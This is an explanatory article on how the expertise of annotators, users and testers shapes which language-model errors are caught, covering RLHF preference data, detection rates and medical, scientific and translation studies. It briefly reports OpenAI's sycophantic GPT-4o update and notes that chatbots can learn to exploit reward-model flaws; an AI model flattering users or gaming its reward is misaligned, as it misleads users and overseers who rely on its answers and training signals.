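# How the expertise of raters and users determines which AI model failures are noticed

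## How a model's error becomes a recorded failure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes wrong. Automatic tests catch some of the errors. To catch many of the others, developers depend on people who read the output: paid annotators who compare answers, members of the public who use the product, and staff testers. These readers' judgements go into the scores that rank models and into the training of the next ones. If no reader recognises one of these errors, it is missing from both, and which errors readers recognise depends partly on what they know.

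In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, a real question about paracetamol from Reddit. The model approved taking 2,000 mg at once, twice a day, because it checked only the daily maximum of 4,000 mg and not the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. A layperson who remembers the daily maximum can check the total and find nothing wrong, while a clinician who knows the single-dose limit will see that each dose is twice the limit. If both rate the answer, the provider's log will contain a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down for the same text. Newer models still make this kind of mistake, but less often. GPT-5.6-terra approved 14.9% of the doses that the dosing rules prohibit, compared with 48.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

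### The steps between an error and its record

For the wrong dose to be recorded as a failure, someone has to see the output, recognise the error and report it or vote against it, and the provider has to keep that report or vote and interpret it correctly. The chance that this happens is roughly the product of the chances at each step, so if most errors are lost at any one step, few are recorded.

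The person who sees a wrong answer is usually the person who asked the question, and people tend to ask about things they do not know. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, describe a ChatGPT answer that reported no interaction between the antiviral Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, a combination that can cause dangerously low blood pressure. They argue that any prescriber would recognise the danger, but a patient's doctor may never see the answer. Etkin and Joralemon cite a survey of nearly 1,700 US physicians in which 29% had never had a patient disclose using AI, although 30% believed that most patients use it.

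A reader can miss an error without feeling any doubt, and so have nothing to report. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, complete and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

Even readers with an opinion seldom record it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined the logs of 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant and found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and explains that users often end the conversation once satisfied. Users who have believed a wrong answer leave in the same way, so a lack of feedback is hard to interpret.

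According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the provider keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time and those that a user has rated for longer, so an unrated wrong answer may be deleted before anyone looks for it.

Even after testers report a problem, a developer can still release the model because other results are favourable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The company gave more weight to the users' response, released a noticeably sycophantic model and began withdrawing it three days later.

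### How feedback becomes training

Developers also use people's judgements to train models, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then to imitate good example answers. Writing ideal answers is slow and expensive, and people often find it much easier to choose the better of two answers. So developers show annotators a prompt with two answers and record which one each annotator prefers. These choices are called preference data.

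Developers use preference data to train a reward model, often a language model whose last layer they have replaced so that it outputs a single score for each answer. A formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would choose the higher-scoring answer, and training adjusts the model until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers in place of the annotators, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot moves from its starting point, since it could otherwise learn to exploit flaws in the reward model.

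A preference label records which answer an annotator chose, but not why. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, in which the prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One answer is only "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and advises checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which is correct. Somebody who follows South African politics would choose it for the name, while somebody who doesn't might choose it for its length and caution, but the label would be the same. If the longer, more cautious answer had contained the wrong name, the uninformed annotator's choice would have trained the reward model to favour a mistake.

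Paid annotators, ordinary users and in-house testers are in very different positions to give feedback. Paid annotators judge whatever the developer assigns them, so they rate every item whether or not they know the subject. Ordinary users choose what to rate. They know their own circumstances and sometimes learn later whether the advice worked, but *Who's in Charge?* points out that they may respond mainly to conversations that went notably well or badly. Their ratings and complaints form part of deployment telemetry, the data that a provider records from real use. There are few in-house testers. At OpenAI they are experienced model designers who spend significant time with each new model and can report that something seems off even when no rating option covers it.

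These sources can also conflict during training. The April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out in *The Expertise Problem* that RLHF algorithms treat all feedback as if it came from a single teacher, although reliability varies between people and, for the same person, from one item to the next. An expert rater is a judge with training or professional experience in the subject of the output. A cardiologist is therefore an expert rater of an answer about the heart drug verapamil but a lay rater of an answer about contract law, however educated or careful they are.

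### Knowledge, training, familiarity and effort

Researchers use the word "expert" for people with quite different advantages. Some know the subject, such as the single-dose limit for paracetamol, and others are trained in the rating task. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) hired fact-checkers who had passed an assessment in finding inaccuracies and supplying valid references. The job did not require a medical background, and a fact-checker without one is a lay rater of medical answers. OpenAI's testers have a third advantage in their familiarity with AI-written output and its typical patterns.

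Raters who can all recognise AI-written text may still disagree about its errors. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, asked three doctors to judge answers by ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2023, to 70 questions about drug treatment. Each doctor identified the AI-written answer in at least 69 of the 70 cases. But the doctor with 1 year of experience reported factual errors in 32 of the AI-written answers, the one with 4 years in 23, and the one with 23 years in 39. With only one doctor at each level, the study cannot show whether these differences come from experience or personal habit.

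In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) had 115 members of the public judge 15 chatbot answers about common symptoms. Neither earlier use of chatbots for medical advice nor self-rated health literacy was significantly associated with trust in the answers. The analysis pooled accurate and inaccurate answers, so it does not show whether either factor helps people spot the inaccurate ones.

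A rater's effort can easily be mistaken for expertise, or hide a lack of it. Cecil and Freedman had 20 annotators read 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, section by section, and then had other people adjudicate the doubtful sections. Measured against the medical adjudicators' verdicts, the AI researchers among the annotators found 37% of the errors, students in medical training 22% and medical experts 12%. The researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, but the medical experts did not. The groups also read different sections, so the figures do not show that doctors are worse judges. They fit the simpler explanation that a lay rater who looks up facts, such as the single-dose limit printed on a paracetamol packet, can find more errors than a professional who relies on memory.

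Knowledge still saves work. When adjudicating, medical experts said that they needed more research in 12% of their first judgements, and fact-checkers in 35%.

### Detection rates, random mistakes and shared errors

The detection rate of a group of judges is the share of errors of a given class that the group recognises when it sees them:

detection rate = errors of the class that the group recognises ÷ errors of the class that the group sees

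An error class is a set of errors that take the same kind of knowledge to recognise. Anyone can see that a table is broken, but few readers outside HIV care would notice a wrong dosing interval for an HIV drug. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* reports a chatbot that advised a two-hour gap between the HIV drug rilpivirine and antacids, where clinical guidelines require four hours. Suppose lay raters catch 90 of 100 formatting faults and 10 of 100 wrong intervals. Their overall rate would be 50%, which is far from the rate for either class and hides how often they miss the errors that could hurt somebody.

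People who fail to reject a wrong answer may be neutral about it rather than accept it. When Denecke and Gabarron showed people an inaccurate answer about chest pain, 42% disagreed that it was accurate, 31% were neutral and 27% accepted it. The false approval rate is the share of judgements on wrong outputs that accept them, so here it was 27%. Across the five inaccurate answers, it ranged from 11% to 36%. Participants also rejected some accurate answers, including one about a child with a high fever that 30% rejected. A judge who rejects everything would catch every error, so the false approval rate should be reported with the rate of false alarms.

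Developers often collect several judgements on each item and take the majority. Suppose that each of nine judges has an 80% chance of recognising an error, and that their lapses are independent, caused by things like tiredness or skipping a line. The majority then misses the error about 2% of the time, compared with 20% for a single judge. Voting helps here because the lapses are random and mostly fall on different items, and because each judge is right more often than not. If each judge had only a 20% chance of recognising the error, the majority would miss it about 98% of the time. It would then be better to investigate every item that at least one judge flags, which would catch 87% of the errors.

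Adding judges does not correct an error that all of them make. If all nine judges check a paracetamol dose only against the daily maximum, all nine approve the wrong answer. The output can also cause a shared error, since a persuasive citation can mislead every physician on a panel. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had been right without AI resisted wrong AI advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but 35% of the time when it had one. Similarly, asking the same model a question several times can produce the same error each time. Kousar and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and GPT-5.6-terra's answers matched its own most common answer 93.6% of the time, although that answer was right on only 54.8% of the questions.

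Shared blind spots are hard to distinguish from random misses in real data. Cecil and Freedman's annotators agreed unanimously on 1,339 sections, but agreed that there was an error in only six of them. In 35 sections, nobody flagged an error even though a deliberately inserted one should have appeared. These misses may reflect a shared blind spot or chance, since the annotators' overall detection rate was 21%, and two independent judges at that rate would both miss 62% of errors by chance. Adding judges would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a larger panel would miss fewer errors by chance but would still miss those in a shared blind spot.

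### Where the reference label comes from

To count the errors that judges miss, a study needs a reference label for each item, meaning a verdict established independently of those judges. Krichevsky and colleagues had no reference labels for their 70 answers, so the doctor who reported 39 errors may have found more of the real errors or raised more false alarms. Denecke and Gabarron set the labels themselves, without a clinician, and if they mislabelled an item, a participant who judged it correctly would be counted as wrong.

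Error labels are fairly reliable when a document settles the matter. In Kousar and colleagues' study, two annotators working from drug labels and a shared guide agreed on 222 of 230 dosing questions. Researchers can also plant the errors themselves. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert one known error into an otherwise unchanged medical answer, so they knew exactly where it was. The error's importance was still in doubt, since pairs of clinical reviewers agreed in 69% of 117 cases on whether it would change diagnosis or management. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than the ones models make unprompted.

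Experts can instead specify in advance which errors to look for. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), 93.4% of Google's AI-written search summaries on medical questions passed a general check for incorrect information. Physicians had also named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 questions, and 22.2% of the summaries for those questions made at least one such claim. The two figures do not cover exactly the same questions, but the gap suggests how much a general check can overlook.

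Most often the label comes from better-qualified judges, who are expensive and sometimes disagree. Cecil and Freedman paid their medical adjudicators $130 an hour, and when two of them reviewed the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time. The choice of reference labels can reverse a result. Cecil and Freedman also used GPT-5 as an LLM judge (a model that scores outputs in place of a human rater). The annotators' unanimous labels confirmed only 2% of the errors GPT-5 flagged, but after medical experts adjudicated the disputed sections, 90% were confirmed.

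Their 21% detection rate is uncertain for the same reason. Adjudicators saw only sections that an annotator or GPT-5 had flagged, plus the 35 with inserted errors, so the count omits any other error that everyone overlooked, and the true rate may be lower. Other features of the design bias the rate in the opposite direction. Adjudicators read the earlier comments before giving their final verdict, and in 8% of judgements the medical experts then changed "no error" to an error. Adjudicators also counted faulty references as errors, although the guidelines had not required the first annotators to check references.

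## Factual and reasoning errors that lay raters miss

Lay raters may miss a factual error because they lack the knowledge to recognise it, or because they don't check something they could have checked without special knowledge. Comparisons of expert and lay judges often mix these two causes, and the best-known comparison, from 2023, is mostly about failure to check.

### Plain errors that crowd workers let through

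Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, picked 40 questions that most people can follow, such as how to deal with stress. They had GPT-4 write six kinds of answer to each. Some were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones could be absurd. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. A crowd of 377 online workers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 annotators with master's degrees, whom Wu and Aji call experts, compared a sample of the same pairs.

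Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which players start level, here at 1,000 points, and gain points by beating opponents. The gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a match, with a tie counting as half a win:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

On accuracy alone, the crowd's choices gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors a rating of 955. An 8-point gap means the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. The choices of the annotators with master's degrees gave ratings of 1,040 and 787, so for them the correct answer would win about 81% of the time.

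Length made the crowd's judgments worse. When asked only which answer was better, the crowd rated long answers with several major errors (1,025) above short correct ones (970), while the graduates rated them well below (892 against 1,029). But the graduates were also poor at judging small errors. One wrong name or number in a long answer lowered its rating by only 25 points, so a fully correct answer would have beaten it just 54% of the time. The graduates also judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, so their ratings are less certain than the crowd's.

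The difference between the graduates and the crowd workers may come largely from care, since the graduates spent about two minutes on each pair, while the crowd workers could submit after 20 seconds. The result isn't evidence that specialist knowledge helps. Doubting the ten cups of coffee doesn't take a degree, the graduates were not specialists in stress or any other topic on the list, and Wu and Aji had deliberately left out questions that needed specialists.

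Confident wording also discourages checking. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several models hidden instructions to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully marked a sample of 300 outputs for each type of error. The crowd reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the wording was assertive. The crowd found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

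Crowd workers also undercounted places where an answer changed information given in the prompt. The prompt was on the screen, so they could have caught these errors without outside knowledge. In a further test, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were off topic but no less true, yet the workers marked more factual errors in them. Some of the factual errors that crowd workers report may therefore reflect a general dislike of the answer rather than a check of the facts.

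The researchers are not subject experts either, and they admit that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Their study, like Wu and Aji's, is best read as comparing hurried judges with careful ones.

*Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* (Reiter, 2023) describes a counselling experiment in which professional knowledge had a clearer role. Therapists and lay people rated "reflections", sentences in which a therapist restates what a client has just said. A model can get a reflection wrong by contradicting the client or adding something the client never said. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.74 for text by GPT-2 and 0.44 for text by its successor, GPT-3. Reiter suggests that the remaining problems were subtler, or that fluent text misled the lay raters.

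Some of that drop could be a statistical effect, because GPT-3 may have written fewer obviously bad reflections, leaving fewer easy cases for the groups to agree on. The lay ratings were also less stable. Both groups rated the same therapist-written reflections more harshly when they appeared alongside GPT-3's text instead of GPT-2's, but the shift was much larger among lay raters.

### Medical answers that lay readers believed

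In medicine, lay readers may have no way to notice that an answer is wrong. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* is the fullest study of what they then believe and intend to do. The researchers collected 150 patient questions and the doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, with "yes" worth three points, "maybe" two and "no" one. The 56% of answers that scored at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy, and the rest counted as low accuracy.

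The researchers then showed lay participants ten random answers each from a pool of 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy ones by GPT-3 and 30 low-accuracy ones by GPT-3. The 96 people whose responses counted did not know who had written each answer and imagined being the patient. Except in the first row, the figures below are averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Participants' judgement | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy | Doctors |
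|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| It is trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| It is complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| I would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| I would look for more information | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| I would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy answers a little lower than the high-accuracy ones, but accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers as valid. If a chatbot's users rated answers in the same way, its provider would see almost the same approval for both. The differences in what participants intended to do were small, and none was statistically significant. The study therefore supports the claim that lay readers barely mark down weak answers. It gives much less support to the stronger claim that lay readers prefer weak answers to a doctor's advice, because the low-accuracy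 answers did not score significantly higher than the doctors' on any measure of quality.

In another experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and about half their guesses were correct. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. Telling people that a doctor had written the answers raised their trust in the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers but had no detectable effect on the low-accuracy ones, which suggests they may have noticed some difference in quality.

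The "low accuracy" label is the weak point. It includes answers that scored nine points from one "yes" and three "maybes", although no physician called them inaccurate. The physicians who set the labels may also have been too harsh. Three of them later rated the doctors' replies, knowing which answers came from AI, and the AI answers scored significantly worse. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference between the AI and the doctors. Some answers may have been labeled low-accuracy because AI wrote them. The 87% figure is therefore only a rough guide to how often lay readers approve wrong answers.

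### What newer studies add

GPT-3 is long out of date, but newer studies have not overturned the basic finding. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people took a test with the help of an AI assistant. Novices mainly used it when they were unsure of an answer. Experts mainly used it to check their own answers, and they were more likely to recognise and ignore information it had made up. People who already have an answer can notice when the assistant contradicts it; otherwise they have to judge the assistant by how it sounds. This finding describes behaviour and does not include a detection rate for either group.

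*Who Thinks First?* (2026) reports detection figures but has no expert group. Its 398 participants noticed and correctly classified between 38% and 45% of the flaws in the passages they judged, depending on the interface. They correctly classified 78% of the flaws they noticed when using an ordinary chatbot, and 90% when using one that unlocked only after they had engaged with the task. Dividing the share of all flaws that were noticed and correctly classified by the share of noticed flaws that were correctly classified gives a detection rate of about 49% for both chatbots. Thinking first therefore helped participants say what was wrong, but they still overlooked about half of the flaws.

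Experts can also miss many errors when a task is hard. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They also rarely changed their own scores after doubting the AI's, so an error that an expert notices can still be missing from the data. The lay raters' 49% came from different materials and errors, so comparing it with the experts' 44% doesn't show that lay people catch more errors than experts.

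Even experts who have worked out the right answer may abandon it after seeing a model's wrong one. The physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* first answered medical questions alone and then saw a model's answer. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer about 65% of the time. Seeing the model's answers still raised their overall accuracy from 71% to 83%. But a provider that graded the model against their final answers would record some of its mistakes as correct.

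Trust has similar effects on ordinary users. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) had people search for information with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Those who trusted it more did better when its answer was correct and worse when it was incorrect. Scepticism and digital literacy, neither of which requires knowledge of the subject, helped people find the right answer after the chatbot gave a wrong one.

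### Errors that take a specialist to recognise

Scientists reading about their own research can see errors that careful outsiders would miss. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists question Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, about papers the scientists had written. The model answered from passages that a search program had pulled from those papers.

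Two scientists wrote 68 questions and commented on the answers. They and a developer of language systems then gave the problems short labels, which the whole team sorted into 20 error patterns in seven categories. Four categories concern the content of an answer: incorrect statements, invented material, missing material and failure to combine several papers. The other three are misread questions, poor formatting and system failures.

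The labels allow a rough comparison between scientists who know the subject and a developer who knows the technology. Of 49 different labels, the scientists and the developer shared 20, only the developer used 14, and only the scientists used 15. One question was about how engineers had tested a set of microphones before using it. The developer noted that the answer lacked crucial information. The scientist recognized that the model had left out the main early test, from which the team had learned most about improving the equipment, and so had misrepresented the sequence of tests.

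Several other errors are hard to see because the surrounding text is consistent with them. When asked about "BVI noise", the model expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of blade vortex interaction, a source of rotor noise. An alert reader might notice that the last letter doesn't match, but only someone who knows acoustics would object that the model then discussed monopole terms when the noise involves dipole terms. In another answer, the model wrote that a diffractive optic changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. These are all real processes, but the device works by diffraction.

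Noticing a reasoning error can also require specialist knowledge. One scientist asked a model about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation", meaning normal running. The system engages only in a crash, so the question contained a contradiction, which the model did not point out. A reader would need to know how the system works to notice the contradiction.

One example in the guidelines that Cecil and Freedman wrote for their medical annotators lists how long freezing takes to kill a parasite in pork as 6 days at 20°F, 12 days at 10°F and 20 days at 5°F. Even a reader who has never heard of the parasite can work out that this is wrong, because the times should get shorter as the freezer gets colder.

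Martin-Boyle and colleagues then tested their list on ten more scientists from a NASA research centre. Each asked 12 questions about three of their own papers, commented freely on the model's answers, and then went through a checklist of 34 questions based on the error patterns. Without the checklist, all ten noticed places where the model had misinterpreted a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one noticed invented details in citations before using the checklist, compared with eight when using it, by the study's own tally.

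The scientists had concentrated on the science and assumed the references were correct. One spotted a faulty citation by chance, because it garbled the scientist's own name. Checking whether a cited article exists takes a library search but no knowledge of acoustics, so a lay rater with clear instructions might catch more of these errors than a specialist who hasn't been told to look for them. The checklist, which several scientists found tiring, also gave them a second look at each answer, and this may account for some of the improvement. Nobody counted all the errors in the answers, so the figures show how many scientists noticed a kind of error at least once, rather than what share of the errors they caught.

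Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) asked experts to mark the exact words that were wrong. Their dataset, HaluQuestQA, contains 698 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each with the top-voted human answer and an answer by GPT-4. The questions cover physics, chemistry, biology, technology, economics, history and law, and the annotators had a degree in the relevant field or were studying for one. They marked about 1,800 passages as factually wrong, irrelevant, incomplete or badly referenced, or as false assumptions in the question.

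The study had no lay group, but Reddit's voters had already approved the human answers. One popular answer said that nuclear weapons are hard to build partly because uranium is fairly rare. The expert annotator marked this claim as false and cited the World Nuclear Association. Another answer, on copyright and trademarks, was criticized for ignoring much of what copyright covers. This is only indirect evidence of what lay readers miss, because people also vote for answers that are clear or funny, and some voters may be experts.

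Both the human and the GPT-4 answers scored well on factual accuracy and relevance but poorly on completeness and references, and most of the experts' complaints were not about false statements. GPT-4 sometimes made up web links. In technology and economics, about 40% of the questions were based on a misconception. A person who asks such a question is poorly equipped to notice when the answer fails to correct it.

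The same experts chose GPT-4's answer over the human one 81% of the time, but they often disagreed with each other. Their agreement averaged 0.36 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.59 in law and 0.01 in physics, though the physics figure comes from only about 14 questions and may be a fluke. Even so, one expert's preference is an unreliable reference label for which of two answers is better, even when that expert can explain a particular mistake well.

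Expertise also comes in degrees. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators judged AI-written research reports either in their broad area or on topics they knew closely. Those who knew the topic closely agreed less with an AI judge about whether citations supported the claims. The researchers suggest this is because people who know the literature have more specific expectations of how much support a claim needs. A general qualification in the field may not be enough to notice when a citation fails to support a claim.

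### Whether time and search can replace knowledge

More time and a search engine should be enough for lay raters who miss errors because they don't check, but may not be enough for those who lack the relevant knowledge. Rein and colleagues (2023) tested this in *GPQA*, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that it would be hard to find the answers through a web search. Skilled non-experts, who were specialists in other sciences, had full access to the web and averaged more than half an hour per question. They got 34% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four options and 65% for specialists in the right field.

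The participants were intelligent and had enough time, so the gap is good evidence that some scientific reasoning depends on training in the subject. But the questions were designed to be too hard for people outside the field, and participants had to choose an answer themselves, without a chatbot's explanation to check. Ordinary chatbot errors may be easier to look up.

The medical study by Cecil and Freedman is closer to everyday rating work, and it had the opposite result. AI researchers who had to look up a source caught about three times the share of errors that the medical experts did. Medical adjudicators confirmed 90% of the errors that the researchers reported, compared with 80% for the medical experts, so the researchers were not simply flagging everything. The ranking was the same when fact-checkers adjudicated, with the researchers catching 35% of errors, medical students 23% and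 medical experts 11%.

The groups' comments suggest they looked for different things. About 12% of the AI researchers' comments and 19% of the students' concerned numbers, which are easy to look up, compared with 6% of the medical experts'. Missing information came up in 25% of the medical experts' comments, 18% of the researchers' and 14% of the students'. To notice that something is missing, a reader has to know what a good answer would contain. However, the groups read different sections, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

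The findings from *GPQA* and from the medical annotators are compatible if search helps mainly with claims that are already written down. A drug's dosing interval is on its label, but the answer to a new problem in quantum mechanics hasn't been published, so a search returns only pages that the reader must know how to apply.

People also rarely look up a sentence that seems fine. Cecil and Freedman's annotators first rated each answer as a whole and then went through it section by section. Most of the longer answers that received the highest accuracy rating had an error in at least one section. A rater who compares two whole answers, as in most preference data, may never read closely enough to notice such errors.

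Expert annotators miss errors too. Cecil and Freedman re-examined part of MedExpert, a set of chatbot answers on pregnancy and young people's mental health that experts had annotated. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the original annotators had left unmarked, and medical adjudicators agreed that 51 of them contained an error. Some of these errors were trivial or outside what the original annotators were checking for. Others could have caused harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor draws fluid from around the fetus.

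### Who detects which errors

The table groups the evidence by error class. "Not measured" means that none of the studies above has a figure for that group. Each row comes from a different task, so figures are comparable within a row at best.

| Error class | Lay raters | Expert raters |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors on everyday topics | Crowd workers' ratings imply that a short correct answer beats a badly wrong one 51% of the time; for graduates, 81% (Wu and Aji) | Not measured |
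| Factual errors in confident wording | Crowd workers report too few, and miss more as the wording becomes more assertive (Hosking and colleagues) | Not measured |
| Medical answers that physicians graded as low accuracy | 87% accepted as valid (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*) | Not measured, since physicians set the labels |
| Errors inside long medical answers | AI researchers who had to find a source caught 37% (Cecil and Freedman) | Medical experts who did not have to caught 12%, on different sections |
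| Flaws in short passages | About 49% noticed (*Who Thinks First?*) | Not measured |
| Errors in AI ratings of teaching videos | Not measured | 44% caught (*EduPanel*) |
| Misinterpreted research papers | Not measured | All ten scientists noticed some in answers about their own papers; share caught not measured (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) |
| Invented citation details | Not measured | One scientist in ten noticed any unprompted, eight with a checklist (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) |
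| Missing information | Not measured | A frequent complaint in HaluQuestQA; share caught not measured (Sachdeva and colleagues) |
| Graduate-level scientific reasoning | 34% of questions right with web search (*GPQA*); detection of a model's errors not measured | 65% of questions right; detection of a model's errors not measured |

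## Expert and lay judgements of translation and prose

No document can settle whether a metaphor is tired or a sentence is clumsy, whereas a drug label or an answer key can settle most disputes about a factual error. When trained readers reject a passage that other people like, the others may have missed a flaw, which is a difference in skill, or noticed it and not minded, which is a difference in taste. A developer can try to fix a lack of skill by training raters or giving them better instructions, but has to decide whose taste a model should serve.

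Translation is the easier case, because the original text shows what the translation ought to mean.

### How professional translators score a translation

WMT, an annual machine translation competition, ranked systems in 2020 using ratings from crowd workers, researchers and some translators. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators reassess a selection of the entries. The texts were news articles translated from English into German and from Chinese into English. Each article had ten translations, two or three by people and the rest by machines.

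Six professionals worked on each language pair, and three of them read each segment, roughly a sentence, in the context of the whole article. They highlighted up to five errors per segment, named the type of each, such as mistranslation or grammar, and graded it as major, minor or neutral. Neutral marks recorded mere opinions and cost nothing. The other marks became penalty points:

segment score = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

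A sentence with one badly mistranslated verb and one slightly awkward phrase would receive 6 penalty points, and a segment too garbled to mark received 25. A missing comma usually added a tenth of a point, but it added five if it changed the meaning, as it would in "Let's eat, grandma". Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it kept the ranking of systems stable while still separating them. The weight does not measure how much a major error harms a reader.

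For Chinese, the competition's crowd workers ranked the human translation last of the nine English versions that the professionals also rated. The crowd workers had compared each version with a reference translation and did not use the Chinese original. The professionals ranked the human translation first, with 3.62 penalty points per segment, against 5.03 for the best machine translation.

Some of that reversal could come from the method. A second comparison in the same study is more informative because crowd workers and a separate group of professionals used the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect, with the original text beside each translation. For Chinese, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, while the crowd ranked them second and seventh. For German, both groups put the same two human translations at the top and the same machine at the bottom.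 But the crowd rated the worst German translations almost as highly as the best, with averages from 4.85 to 5.31, compared with 3.32 to 5.16 for the professionals.

Linguists produced one of the German translations by rewording an existing one as much as they could while keeping its meaning. The professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation, while the crowd ranked it fifth, behind two of them. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check. The competition's raters for German, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked the reworded translation last of the ten, so this preference is not confined to crowd workers.

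These results mostly fit a difference in skill. Mistranslations made up 42% of the errors in the Chinese-to-English texts, and the professionals graded most of them as major, but only about a tenth of the fluency errors. Readers can often find a fluency error from the English alone, but they usually have to understand the Chinese to find a mistranslation. Professionals also disagree with one another, and *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement varies substantially with the languages, the subject and the marking scheme.

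Professionals no longer always prefer the human version. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), two professional evaluators marked English translations of texts from 33 Japanese companies, and ChatGPT did better than the human translators when it had a written specification of the translation's purpose. Less widely used languages can still be harder for models. For medical texts in Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) reports average ratings of 4.43 out of 5 for human translations and 4.02 for a language model's.

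### Literary imitation and the two groups of readers

Fiction has no source text against which to check a reader's judgement. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared trained and general readers in a preregistered study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. They recruited 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, they had 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen. Three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, worked from the same instructions.

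The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages in pairs, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. In one task, readers chose the better-written passage. In another, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the closer imitation. These comparisons and a later round on specially trained models produced 10,920 judgements.

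Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a passage that readers choose 75% of the time has odds of 3. Here the odds ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. A value above 1 favours AI and a value below 1 favours the human writer. Readers had to choose one or the other, so if p is the share of choices that went to AI:

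odds ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ ((1 − p) ÷ p) = (p ÷ (1 − p))²

These odds ratios are the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage, so they make preferences look more extreme than they are. Trained readers' odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality means they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. Reading 0.13 as simple odds would give 12%. General readers' 1.82 corresponds to about 57%. The table gives both odds ratios and percentages.

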